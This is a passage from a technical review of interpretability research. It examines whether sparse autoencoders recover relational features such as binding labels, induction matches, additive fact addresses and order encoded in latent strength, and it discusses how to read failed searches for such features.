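An SAE may learn combinations even when the activations are just sums of separate features. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tested this with a network that compressed two pairs of features, like two colors and two shapes, into two dimensions. The SAEs mostly learned latents for the combinations, because this lowers the sparsity penalty. If a color and a shape each have strength 1 and lie at right angles, two separate latents add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, while one latent for the combination has strength √2 and adds about 1.41. SAEs did not reliably find the separate features even when 75 percent of the examples contained only one of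 them. The test had only four features and four combinations, so it is weak evidence about large dictionaries, where combinations far outnumber features.

### Labels shared between positions

A network can also leave two items where they are and mark them as belonging together. One item's activation can contain the other's position (a pointer), or both activations can contain the same label. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) found that language models use something like shared labels.

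Their main task gave a model two facts, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the activation at a country is a sum of two vectors, one for the country and one for a label they call a binding ID:

activation at country a in pair k = f(a) + b(k)

The names carry matching labels. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt averaged country activations over many prompts and subtracted the first pair's average from the second's, which leaves b(2) − b(1). Adding this difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should make the model place Alice in Bangkok. In LLaMA-30B, the share of answers that fit the original text fell from at least 99 percent to at most 3 percent. Swapping the names' labels instead had the same effect, and swapping the labels of both names and countries brought the share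 back to at least 97 percent. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The labels also carried over between tasks. With three pairs, labels taken from a task about colored shapes gave 71 percent accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88 percent for labels from the capitals task itself and 33 percent for chance. However, Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

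Wattenberg and Viégas saw binding IDs as another possible source of dark matter. A label only has to differ from the other labels in the same text, so a model could in principle pick new random ones each time. No direction would then recur often enough for a dictionary to learn it. But random labels would have cancelled out when Feng and Steinhardt averaged over many prompts, and their averages worked. Later studies found that the labels reflect order. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a subspace that encodes whether an item came first, second and so on, and showed that this subspace affects which items the model binds together.

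*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) extended this to texts that state several facts about each person, such as where Sean is from and where he lives now. In the middle layers of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the activation at each city encodes which person the city is linked to and by which kind of fact. These combinations form a grid along two main directions. Moving an activation across the grid changed the model's answers, while disturbing it along random directions had little or no effect.

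A dictionary could therefore have latents for "first pair" and "second pair", or for regions of the grid, but these latents wouldn't represent the relation between Alice and France. The "first pair" latent at "France" would be just as active if the text had named Carol instead of Alice. Matching labels connect Alice and France, and that match is a relation between positions. Feng and Steinhardt guessed that attention heads compare the labels, and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) has since found order labels in queries and keys.

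Order labels are only part of the mechanism. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) gave models lists of up to 20 groups of bound items. For groups in the middle of a long list, the order label alone explained only about 20 percent of Gemma-2-2B's answers. Models also use the words themselves. In "Ann loves pie", attention can copy "Ann" to the position of "pie", and a later question about Ann can find "pie" that way. The activation at "pie" then contains both items, so a dictionary might show an "Ann" latent there. Attention can't copy "pie" back to "Ann", because "Ann" comes first, so to answer "Who loves pie?" the model retrieves a direct pointer to "Ann". A combination of all three mechanisms matched the models' predicted next words with 95 percent agreement.

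### Relations that take two vectors to read

Some relations are visible only when the analyst compares two vectors. The best-known examples come from word embeddings, where the difference between "king" and "queen" is close to the difference between "man" and "woman". The shared difference represents the relation, which no single word's vector contains.

Grammar offers a less familiar case. In a parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on, the distance between two words is the number of links between them. Wattenberg and Viégas describe work on BERT, an older language model that reads text in both directions, which found a matrix M such that for any two words i and j in a sentence

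‖Mtᵢ − Mtⱼ‖² ≈ distance between i and j in the tree

where tᵢ and tⱼ are their activations in a middle layer. In "old dogs bark", "old" depends on "dogs" and "dogs" on "bark". If M places "bark" at (0, 0), "dogs" at (1, 0) and "old" at (1, 1), the squared distances are 1 for each linked pair and 2 for "old" and "bark", exactly as in the tree.

Expanding the square gives one term for each word alone and a third term, −2(Mtᵢ)·(Mtⱼ), that depends on both words together. Because of this third term, the distance is not a sum of separate scores for each word. A dictionary could reconstruct all three activations perfectly without having a latent for any of the distances, though an analyst could calculate the distances from the reconstructions.

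### When a relation becomes a property of one position

Attention can turn a relation between two positions into a property of the position that receives the information. The echo features are an example. If a layer adds Atᵢ₋₁ to the activation at position i, the direction Avᵢ for the word "thank" means "the previous token was 'thank'". A dictionary can represent this with a single latent, like any other property.

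Matching can leave the same kind of trace. Language models often continue repeated sequences, predicting B after "A B … A". Researchers call this induction, and the attention heads that do it induction heads. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the combined output of all the heads in a layer. In a two-layer model, they found a latent that activates when the current token was followed by "board" earlier in the text.

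They checked that the latent depends on the repetition and does more than predict "board". When a sentence about fingernails on a chalkboard broke off after "chalk", the model confidently predicted "board", but the latent stayed off. It switched on when "chalkboard" also appeared earlier in the text. One induction head accounted for 94 percent of the variation in the latent's strength. The latent was one of 586 that came mainly from this head. Of these, 450 passed an automatic test for induction, compared with 3 of 500 controls.

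In GPT-2 Small, Kissane and colleagues found latents for repeated tokens, some of which also encode where the earlier copy was. If a sentence mentions "John and Mary" and later says that John gave something away, the model can predict that "Mary" received it. Three latents that matter for this prediction are active at the repeated name and depend on whether its first copy came before or after "and". To test this interpretation, the researchers replaced the attention outputs at the repeated name with outputs from other prompts. The model kept 93 percent of its preference for the right name when the other prompts had different names and word positions but the repeated name first appeared on the same side of "and". It kept 43 percent when the only change was replacing "and" with "alongside".

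Later work has found more latents of this kind. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) lists one that switches on only if the final token appeared earlier in the prompt, and *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) reports one that matches opening and closing brackets in a small model trained on bracket sequences.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced whole attention layers with thousands of small heads, each of which writes a single direction. These again included induction heads, along with heads for "the previous token was 'make'" and similar properties. One induction head predicts "you". Its queries come mainly from latents for the current token, such as "thank", and its keys from latents for "the previous token was 'thank'" and "the current token is 'you'". The result of one attention step thus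 becomes an input to the next comparison. About a quarter of the small heads corresponded to work that the original model spread over several heads, which helps explain why looking at one head at a time can miss such steps.

The early dictionaries may also have missed many relations because they had too few working latents. A family like induction can need a latent for every token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 in Kissane and colleagues' two-layer model. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found that attention outputs effectively use only about 60 percent of the available dimensions, and that SAEs trained on them tend to have many dead latents, which never switch on. In an SAE with a million latents on Llama-3.1-8B, 87 percent were dead. That share fell below 1 percent when they started the latents in the part of the space that the outputs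 use and switched to a different optimizer.

A larger dictionary with no dead latents would still not show how the model compares words. The "board" latent can switch on at a second "black" after "blackboard" or at a second "chalk" after "chalkboard". In both cases it represents that "board" should come next because of a repetition, but it doesn't identify the word that matched. The model made the match in the attention scores, and Kissane and colleagues say their SAEs leave the computation of these scores largely unexplained.

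## Do sparse autoencoders recover relations known to be present in small transformers?

When an SAE trained on a large language model has no latent for some relation, the SAE may have missed it or the activation may not contain it, and it is hard to tell which. This is easier to tell in small transformers trained on artificial tasks, because researchers can first work out how the network solves the task, then check whether an SAE finds the parts of that solution.

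### A transformer that looks up facts

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, examines this question for binding facts together. *Investigating Relational Composition*, a write-up by a project member, gives most of the details.

Each prompt lists five to eight made-up facts and ends with a question. A fact consists of an entity, a relation, a value and a comma. With words in place of the artificial tokens, a shortened prompt might read "Alice lives-in Paris, Bob lives-in London, Bob works-in Rome, lives-in Bob ?", and the right answer is "London". The question puts the relation before the entity, so the model can't answer just by continuing a repeated sequence, as an induction head would.

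The model has two layers with two attention heads each, no MLPs, and activations with 256 entries. After training on 16 million examples, it answered every test question correctly.

In the first layer, two heads copy each fact to its comma. One copies the entity and the relation, which together form the fact's address, and the other copies the value, or payload. Before this layer, a linear probe at the comma identified the value 1.13 percent of the time, about as often as guessing among 100 possible values. After it, probes on the payload head's output identified the value every time, and probes on the address head's output identified the entity, the relation and their combination every time.

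At the question mark, the address head also collects the question's entity and relation. In the second layer, both heads compare this query with the keys at the commas and copy the payload from the best match. The correct comma had the highest score in all 8,000 test prompts.

The model could have learned an unrelated vector for each of the 1,000 possible addresses, like a lookup table. To check, the researchers averaged the address head's output for each address and fitted a sum:

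address(e, r) ≈ μ + uₑ + vᵣ

Here μ is the same for all addresses, uₑ depends only on the entity, and vᵣ depends only on the relation. The sum explained 99.8 percent of the variance between the averages, so the model builds an address from two nearly independent parts.

Such a sum is enough to find the right fact. Suppose the dot product of query and key increases by one if the entities match and by one if the relations match. The fact that answers the question then scores two, and every other fact scores at most one.

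The researchers then tested whether the model uses the addresses. They took an address that matched the question and patched it into the comma of a different fact. With two matching addresses in the prompt, the model's prediction became uncertain between the two values. When they also corrupted the original address, the model switched to the other fact's value. Together, the two changes moved the right value's score from an average of 24.46 above the other's to 24.49 below it.

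### The SAE's scores

The researchers trained two BatchTopK SAEs on the activations at the commas, one on the address head's output and one on the residual stream after the first layer. BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest strengths across a whole batch of activations, so the number of active latents can vary from one activation to the next. Each had 1,024 latents, with an average of eight active at a time. Their reconstructions explained 99.9 and 99.7 percent of the variance, and the model still solved the task perfectly when it ran on the reconstructed activations.

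To find out what the latents represent, the researchers treated each one as a detector. A detector's precision P is the share of its activations that are correct, and its recall R is the share of the cases it should detect that it does detect. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

To score entities, for example, the researchers picked the latent with the highest F1 for each entity and averaged these F1 scores. This average is called best-F1, and a perfect score is 1.

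| Activation | What the latent should detect | Linear probe accuracy | Best-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address head's output | Entity | 100% | 0.585 |
| Address head's output | Relation | 100% | 0.778 |
| Residual stream | Full address | 100% | 0.195 |
| Residual stream | Payload | 100% | 0.958 |

The SAE has clean latents for the payload but not for the full address, so *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* presents the address as something the model uses but the SAE does not cleanly expose. The paper connects this to the worry about dark matter, but says it is not a full example.

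### What would a perfect dictionary score?

A perfect dictionary could score close to 0.195, even though that score looks like the clearest failure in the table. The address is a sum of two parts, so a natural sparse code for it has one latent for the entity, another for the relation and none for the full address.

We can work out how such a dictionary would score. The 1,000 addresses would fit 100 entities and 10 relations, so suppose those are the numbers and all addresses are equally common. The best single latent for "Alice lives-in" is then the one for Alice. It is active for every fact with that address, so its recall is 1. But it is also active for Alice's nine other relations, so its precision is 0.1:

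F1 = 2 × 0.1 × 1 / (0.1 + 1) ≈ 0.18

The "lives-in" latent does worse, with a precision of 0.01 and an F1 of about 0.02. A dictionary that found every part of every address would therefore score about 0.18 on full addresses, slightly less than the real SAE.

An SAE could also learn one latent per address, with a threshold high enough to exclude facts that share only one part of the address. But in the residual stream this would take 1,000 latents for addresses and 100 for payloads, and the SAE had only 1,024. With separate latents for each part, it would need only 210. Training also put little pressure on the SAE to merge the parts, because it could use about eight latents per activation and had no penalty on their strengths.

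The probe for full addresses can reach perfect accuracy using only separate information about the entity and the relation. It scores each of the 1,000 addresses and picks the highest. If each score is the sum of a score for the entity and a score for the relation, the right address gets the highest score. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the SAE missed a separate "Alice lives-in" feature.

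The separate scores for entities and relations are better evidence about the SAE. A dictionary with one perfect latent for each entity and each relation would score 1 on both. A dictionary with one perfect latent per address would score 0.18 on entities and 0.02 on relations, because each latent would cover a tenth of an entity's facts and a hundredth of a relation's. The SAE scored 0.585 on entities and 0.778 on relations, so it found much of the two-part structure in the address head's output but did not give each part one clean latent.

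### Why a low best-F1 can mislead

Even these scores may understate what the dictionary contains, because best-F1 uses only the single best latent. Suppose two latents are active only for Alice, each for a different half of her facts. Read together, they identify Alice without error, but each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. If three latents split the facts equally, each has an F1 of 0.5.

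A single F1 score also can't distinguish missed facts from false activations. A latent would score 0.585 if it activated on 41 percent of Alice's facts and on no one else's, or if it activated on all of Alice's facts but 59 percent of its activations were on other people's facts.

The cutoff for counting a latent as active also matters. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) and *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) both count any strength above zero, which is a common choice. With this cutoff, a latent with strength 5 for Alice and 0.1 for everyone else counts as active for everyone, so it looks useless as a detector of Alice.

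Other biases raise the score. Picking the best match from many latents produces some good matches by chance, and a larger dictionary produces more. Klotz and colleagues, who work with image models, correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE with random weights. The binding results don't include this baseline.

The SAE's settings may partly explain its scores. An address needs two active latents, but the SAE used about eight. *Sparse but Wrong* tested the effect of such a mismatch on artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with 11 active latents learned all the features exactly. With 18, some latents mixed several features, though many were still correct. With 5, every latent was affected. The binding SAEs might therefore have found cleaner parts with fewer active latents, which would take little compute to test.

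Their near-perfect reconstruction doesn't rule out this problem. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained a BatchTopK SAE with k = 100 on this data. The SAE explained 89 percent of the variance, but the average similarity between a true feature's direction and the closest learned one was only 0.49, where 1 means a perfect match.

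### Testing two latents together

A better test for the address "Alice lives-in" would require two latents to be active at once. We could choose the best latent for "Alice" and the best one for "lives-in", predict the address whenever both are active, and score the prediction on new prompts. A perfect dictionary of parts would score 1 instead of 0.18.

If prompts with "Alice lives-in" are used to select latents, a latent for that combination could be mistaken for a latent for Alice. Leaving those prompts out prevents this. Choosing the latent for each part separately is also better than searching all pairs, because 1,024 latents form more than 500,000 pairs and some would match an address by chance. Running the same procedure on an untrained SAE would give a baseline.

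Klotz and colleagues score groups of latents. Their method builds a group one latent at a time and counts the concept as present if any member is on. This works well when several latents each cover some of Alice's facts. It fails for an address, because "Alice or lives-in" covers 109 of the 1,000 addresses and has an F1 of 0.02. A full test would use "or" to combine latents for the same part of the address and "and" to combine the two parts.

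Another of their methods would be easier to apply to the binding model. They make pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly, and check whether the matched latents switch on or off as expected. We could replace "Alice" with "Bob" in one fact and check whether the entity latents change while the relation latents stay the same. We could also make the swap inside the dictionary by turning off Alice's latents at the comma and turning on Bob's. If these latents capture what the model uses, the model should then retrieve the fact when asked about Bob.

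*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards et al., 2024) applies a similar test to small transformers trained to find paths through mazes. The prompt lists which neighboring cells are connected, with a semicolon after each connection. Attention heads in the first layer gather the two connected cells at the semicolon, much as the binding model gathers a fact at its comma.

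Spies and colleagues trained an SAE on the residual stream after the first layer of each of two such models. They then used decision trees to predict, from the latents at a semicolon, which connection the prompt had just listed. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to latent strengths, so it can detect a combination that no single latent represents. In one model, a single latent was almost enough to identify each connection. In the other, the trees used two latents for each connection, one specific to it and one shared by all connections.

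In another experiment, switching on the latents for a connection that the maze didn't have could make a model plan a path through it. In the model with the two-latent code, switching on only the specific latent worked in 35 percent of cases.

So an SAE can learn a latent for a relation between two items. But this was easier in the maze task than in the binding task. A 7 × 7 grid has only 84 connections between neighboring cells, and each SAE had about 2,000 latents. Their sparsity penalty also favored using one latent for a combination over two for its parts. The MLP in the maze model's first layer may also have helped by writing a separate direction for a connection, while the binding model has no MLPs.

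Even a perfect dictionary of the binding model's activations at the commas would leave out one relation the task depends on, the match between a fact and the question. The question comes later in the prompt, and the model computes the match in the second layer's attention scores.

### When the order is in the strengths

The binding model gives entities and relations separate directions. *Order by Scale* (2025) found a different solution in another small attention-only transformer. Its task was to copy two tokens in the right order. The model combines both tokens in one activation as a weighted sum, which we can write in simplified form as

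z = αx + βy

where x is the vector for the first token, y is the vector for the second, and α and β are their weights. Both tokens use the same set of directions. The model represents their order by how much of each vector it adds.

Suppose α is 0.7 and β is 0.3, and a perfect dictionary has one latent for "cat" and one for "dog". These are the strengths:

| Input | "cat" latent | "dog" latent |
|---|---|---|
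| cat, dog | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| dog, cat | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Both latents are active in both rows, so a list of active latents doesn't show which word came first. If we use the "cat" latent to detect "cat came first", it is right half the time and detects every case, for an F1 of 0.67, the same as a detector that always outputs yes. If we count the latent as active only above 0.5, the F1 rises to 1 with the same dictionary.

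A separable comparison of two strengths gives the order here, but only if the words start with similar strengths. If the vector for "dog" were three times as long, "cat, dog" would give strengths of 0.7 and 0.9, and the order would appear reversed.

A follow-up, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026), trained SAEs on this model and found latents that reflected the order in their strength, not only in whether they were on. In one SAE, a latent's strength correlated at 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first token than to the second. For 98 percent of the latents, the absolute correlation was below 0.004.

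Attention may copy information about each token's position along with the token itself, which could explain how one latent does this for many different pairs of tokens. The activation would then also contain αp₁ + βp₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the directions for the two positions. A latent that reads p₁ − p₂ would track the difference between α and β, whatever the tokens were.

The researchers also rescaled this latent to test whether it affects the output. The model swapped the two tokens in 49.8 percent of all outputs, and in 77.8 percent of those where the latent was active. Rescaling a latent with a strength of zero changes nothing, so all the swaps came from cases where it was active, and it must have been active in about 64 percent of cases (49.8/77.8). Multiplying an active latent by a positive number leaves it active, so a measure of only whether the latent is on or off would show no change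 even when the model swapped the tokens.

Klotz and colleagues deliberately ignore how strongly a latent activates, because they consider a latent poorly separated if different strengths stand for different concepts. This criterion is reasonable for listing the concepts in an image, but it would give a low score to a latent that represents order by how strongly it activates, even when that strength is what an analyst needs to know.

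How strongly a latent activates also carries information in ordinary language models. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, trained SAEs and transcoders on SmolLM2, a small language model, and restricted each latent to the values 0 and 1. The reconstructions got worse, and so did the model's predictions when it ran on them. But the information in a latent's strength doesn't have to be about relations. In one transcoder without the restriction, a latent activated strongly on documentation inside Python code and weakly on a mix of unrelated text.

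### How far do the toy results carry over?

Someone looking for a latent that is on exactly when a relation holds could miss the relation in both toy models, even with a perfect dictionary. In the binding model, an analyst has to read two latents together, though it could be enough to know whether each is on. One latent could be enough in the copying model, but the analyst has to read how strongly it is active.

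This point about searches also applies to language models, because it depends only on how an activation stores the relation. It is less certain whether language models store relations in these ways. *Order by Scale* left the search for its mechanism in language models to future work. There is a closer parallel to the additive address in Llama and Qwen models, where Dai and colleagues found that the activation at a city encodes both a person and a kind of fact. But *Relational composition during attribute retrieval in GPT is not purely linear* (2024) studied how GPT-J recalls facts such as the color of a banana, and found limits to how well a linear account generalizes. GPT-J recalls these facts from training, though, while the toy model is given its facts in the prompt.

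The SAE scores are harder to apply to language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that tests on artificial data set a minimum standard, because a type of SAE that fails on activations that really are sparse sums of directions is unlikely to work on a language model, whose activations may be only roughly like that. None of the five types they tested was perfect. The binding model is a much easier case than their benchmark, because each of its roughly 210 parts could have its own dimension in an activation with 256 entries. The entity score of 0.585 is therefore a bad sign, but it comes from a single combination of dictionary size and sparsity, so it doesn't show that SAEs in general would fail on this model.

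Researchers may often need to read several latents together in language models too. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found groups of latents in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b that tend to be active together, especially in small SAEs. Many of these groups made more sense as regions of activation space than as lists of independent features.

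## What does it show when a search for a relational feature in a language model fails?

Nobody knows in advance which relations an activation in a full-size language model contains. Researchers usually search by running the model on texts with and without some property, then ranking the latents by how much their strengths differ between the two sets. This can mislead because a latent may rank high by responding to a word that often appears with the property, or no latent may stand out even though the model represents the property.

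*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) lists a latent labeled "comparative or equality expressions", which activates on phrases that state a comparison, such as "just as … as". A prompt can contain a match without such a phrase, for example by giving the same name twice, so this latent is not evidence that the model has compared anything.

### Latents that follow words

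The largest test of this problem concerns reasoning, which involves many relations between parts of a text, as when a later step revises an earlier one. Several studies had compared written-out reasoning with other text and interpreted the latents that differed most as reasoning features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such latents are reasoning features.

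They sampled 1,000 texts from each of two reasoning datasets and from a collection of general web text, and cut each text to 64 tokens. For each latent, they took its highest strength in each text and calculated Cohen's d between a reasoning dataset and the web text, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. The 100 latents with the highest d became candidates. They did this for 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

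Next, they found the tokens that activated each candidate most and inserted a few of these tokens into the web text. A latent for reasoning should not activate just because "wait" has been inserted into a news article. Depending on the combination, 45 to 90 percent of the candidates activated significantly more strongly. That range includes effects as small as d = 0.2. If only large effects (d of 0.8 or more) are counted, the range is 23 to 66 percent across the 14 main combinations.

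The study tested up to 20 of the passing candidates per combination, 248 in all. For each latent, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a guess at what it detected and then wrote possible counterexamples. A text without reasoning that fitted the guess counted as a counterexample if it activated the latent to at least half its highest strength on the reasoning texts. A paraphrase of one of the latent's most activating reasoning passages counted if it stayed below 5 percent. None of the 248 latents passed this test. Many activated on openers such as "Let's break down" or academic phrases such as "We are given".

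This is strong evidence against calling any one of these latents a reasoning detector, but weaker evidence about what the dictionaries contain. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find a few exceptions, so a latent that classified 95 percent of ordinary texts correctly could still fail. The test also had no positive control, such as a latent already known to track something abstract, to show that a good latent would pass.

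Ma and colleagues also suggest why sparsity might favor words. Suppose reasoning texts share a cue with its own direction, while everything else that sets them apart varies over many directions. As before, a sparsity penalty λ subtracts λ/2 from each strength and removes any strength smaller than that. Let the cue have strength 1, and let the rest have strengths of about 0.1 in each of 100 directions, so that their squares also sum to about 1. With λ = 0.4, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8, but most of the other strengths fall below 0.2 and disappear, leaving about 1 percent of their summed squares. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK.

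The argument depends on how the model stores the relation. If the model stores it along a single direction, a sparse dictionary could keep it as easily as the cue.

### Averaging over longer passages

A search over single tokens may miss something that unfolds over several sentences. In one reasoning sample from *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), an SAE's most active latent changed at 58% of tokens and did not follow the phases of the reasoning.

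In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. Their Mean-Chunk SAE averages the activations over a chunk and reconstructs that average. The Cross-Chunk SAE instead predicts the average of a neighboring chunk, which the model processed separately, and the Joint-Chunk SAE does both. They compared these with two token-level SAEs: an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and a Temporal SAE, whose training encourages neighboring tokens to share latents. All five had 65,536 latents and used activations from layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base.

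Averaging can bring out a weak signal. Suppose backtracking adds 0.3 along some direction at every token, while unrelated content adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. At one token, the noise hides the signal. If the noise is independent from token to token, averaging over 100 tokens reduces its standard deviation to 0.1, while the signal stays at 0.3.

Averaging activations across positions cannot create a relation that the model did not compute. The dot product of an encoder direction e with the average activation is the average of the dot products e·h at the separate positions. Because this average only adds up separate scores, it can't be used to determine whether two items match.

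The researchers tested five kinds of reasoning: causal mechanisms, planning, backtracking, conditional assumptions and induction. For each kind, they used 400 passages to choose one latent per SAE and kept 100 for testing. They set each latent's cutoff so that the latent flagged at most 5 percent of ordinary documents. A language model then wrote two passages for each test passage, one that expressed the relation without the cue words and one that used cue words without the relation. For backtracking, an example of the first is "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", and an example of the second is "Please wait by the entrance".

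Without the cue words, the Mean-Chunk latent detected 66 percent of the backtracking passages, and both token-level latents detected under 5 percent. On the original passages, the Temporal SAE did best over all five relations. A combined score averages how often a latent detects the relation without cues and how often it stays off when only the cues are present. A latent that never activated would score 50 percent. Joint-Chunk did only moderately better than that, scoring 59.2 to 64.0 percent with three different settings. BatchTopK did slightly worse, at 46.6 percent, and Temporal much worse, at 25.9 percent.

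The test also favors the chunk-level SAEs. The cue-free passages left out words that had activated the BatchTopK and Temporal latents, and the cue-only passages included such words. No passages were designed around the weaknesses of the chunk-level latents. For example, a chunk-level latent for words about obstacles, such as "blocked", might pass both tests without representing that a plan had changed. The results also depend on the scoring rule. When Wang and colleagues averaged the token-level latents over 128-token chunks and reset the cutoffs, BatchTopK's detection rate on the original backtracking passages fell by 31 points, but its rejection rate on the cue-only passages rose by 24 points.

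Still, the 66 percent shows that the activations contained evidence of backtracking, or of something that usually comes with it, that the two token-level latents missed.

### Searches for relations between two things

*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a construction-safety study, came closer to testing a relation between two items. It examined how Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, judges whether an excavator could hit a worker. The researchers edited photographs to make 355 pairs of images, pasting the same worker close to the excavator in one image and far from it in the other.

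The paper measures detection by AUROC, the chance that a random near image scores higher than a random far one, so guessing gives 0.5. A linear probe on layer 21 reached 0.824 for near versus far, while the best single latent reached only 0.548. Single latents at earlier stages detected the objects about as well as the probe detected the relation, with 0.857 for the worker and 0.826 for the excavator. The paper concludes that the model represents the relation across many units rather than in one feature.

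That may be right, but the SAEs also left 16 to 20 percent of the variance in the activations unexplained, and the relation could be in that part. The probe may not have detected the relation either, since its AUROC on unedited photographs was 0.521, close to chance. The editing procedure often put the far worker as far from the excavator as the image allowed, so the probe may have used the worker's position in the image, which is a property of one object rather than a relation between two.

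Some searches have succeeded, finding latents for repeated tokens, matching brackets, and conflicts between a prompt and what a model remembers from training. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes a method called SpARE, which found latents that correlate with whether the model relies on the prompt or its memory. Changing these latents pushes the model toward one or the other. According to *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), the middle layers also carry a signal that the two disagree. These results come close to a contradiction latent, but a latent can track which source the model follows without representing the disagreement. The remembered fact also comes from the model's weights, not from a second input.

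### What a failed search can mean

When no latent tracks a relation, at least six explanations are possible, and different checks can tell them apart.

| Explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't compute the relation | Change only the relation in the input | The answer stays the same, and probes fail at every layer |
| It is at another layer or position | Repeat the probe on raw activations elsewhere | The probe succeeds only elsewhere |
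| Attention computes it but never writes it down | Change the attention scores between the two items | The answer changes, but probes on activations fail |
| The SAE leaves it in the reconstruction error | Probe the error, x − x̂ | The error probe succeeds, and a probe on x̂ does much worse |
| It is split over many latents | Probe all the latents together | The joint probe succeeds, but no single latent does |
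| It is in how strongly latents activate | Compare probes on strengths and on on/off values | Only the probe on strengths succeeds |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. In the excavator study, the model gave the near image a higher hazard score in 78.6 percent of pairs, so its answers depended on where the worker stood. This makes the first explanation unlikely for the edited images, though the model may have used the worker's position in the picture instead of the distance.

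When a probe on the raw activation succeeds, its score shows where the dictionary put the information. Let w be the probe's direction and e the SAE's error, so that x = x̂ + e. Then

w·x = w·b + z₁(w·d₁) + … + zₙ(w·dₙ) + w·e

Suppose the score averages 2.0 higher for matching pairs than for mismatched ones. If the reconstruction error accounts for 1.2 of that difference and 40 latents account for 0.02 each, the SAE has lost more than half of the signal and spread the rest over too many latents for a search of single latents to find it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) likewise recommends checking that the reconstruction preserves a probe's signal before studying the latents. It also warns that the latents most aligned with a probe may not be the ones that affect behavior. Testing whether they do requires interventions.

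A dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately and still split information between latents. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) shows this for a linear autoencoder. If two dictionary directions are at right angles, turning both by 45 degrees within their plane leaves every reconstruction unchanged but spreads information that was in one latent across both. Sparsity usually favors some directions over others, but not necessarily those that isolate a relation.

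Probe results also need checking. A probe may memorize its training examples, so *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) also trained each probe on a control task and subtracted the control's score. Without this step, the researchers would have wrongly concluded that object color was readable in all six of their models. A probe may also read something related to its target instead of the target itself. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic, probes succeeded in 89 percent of 1,620 cases, but the directions for most pairs of concepts overlapped more than chance would predict.

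The test of a probe for "same or different" should use words that never appeared in the probe's training pairs, so that it can't pass by memorizing matches. If an activation encodes both words, a nonlinear probe may also succeed by comparing them itself, even if the model never does.

A positive control tests whether the search can find a relational feature that is known to be present. Researchers could add a small vector to the activations whenever two words match, train an SAE on the result and run the same search. If the search misses this planted feature, its failure to find a natural one is only weak evidence that none exists. If it finds the planted feature, the original failure is better evidence that the model doesn't represent the relation as a single direction of similar strength.

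The planted relation should also be as rare as the real one. In artificial data with features of very different frequencies, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that three of four SAE types recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them the most common ones.

Similar tools already exist. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) built artificial tasks whose target is a combination of known features, such as "both of these are active". Chanin also included a perfect dictionary and SAEs with random weights, which show the highest and lowest scores to expect. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model whose MLP neurons are interpretable enough to serve as a reference. Transcoders recovered the neurons' directions with 52.6 percent higher cosine similarity than SAEs did, so a search may also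 fail because of the type of dictionary used.

### Could a random dictionary do as well?

A search can also appear to succeed by luck. Suppose someone tests 73,728 latents, none of them related to matching, on 50 matching and 50 mismatched pairs. For an unrelated latent whose strength varies continuously, AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.06. If the latents are independent, the best of them will score about 0.75. Testing that latent on new pairs catches the error, because its expected score there is 0.5.

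Testing on new data can't show whether training the dictionary contributed anything, because even a random direction may have a real correlation with a topic or a word. *Sanity Checks* tested whether training helped by fixing parts of an SAE at random values. One version froze the decoder's directions and another froze the encoder's. A third let the decoder's directions move but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or more.

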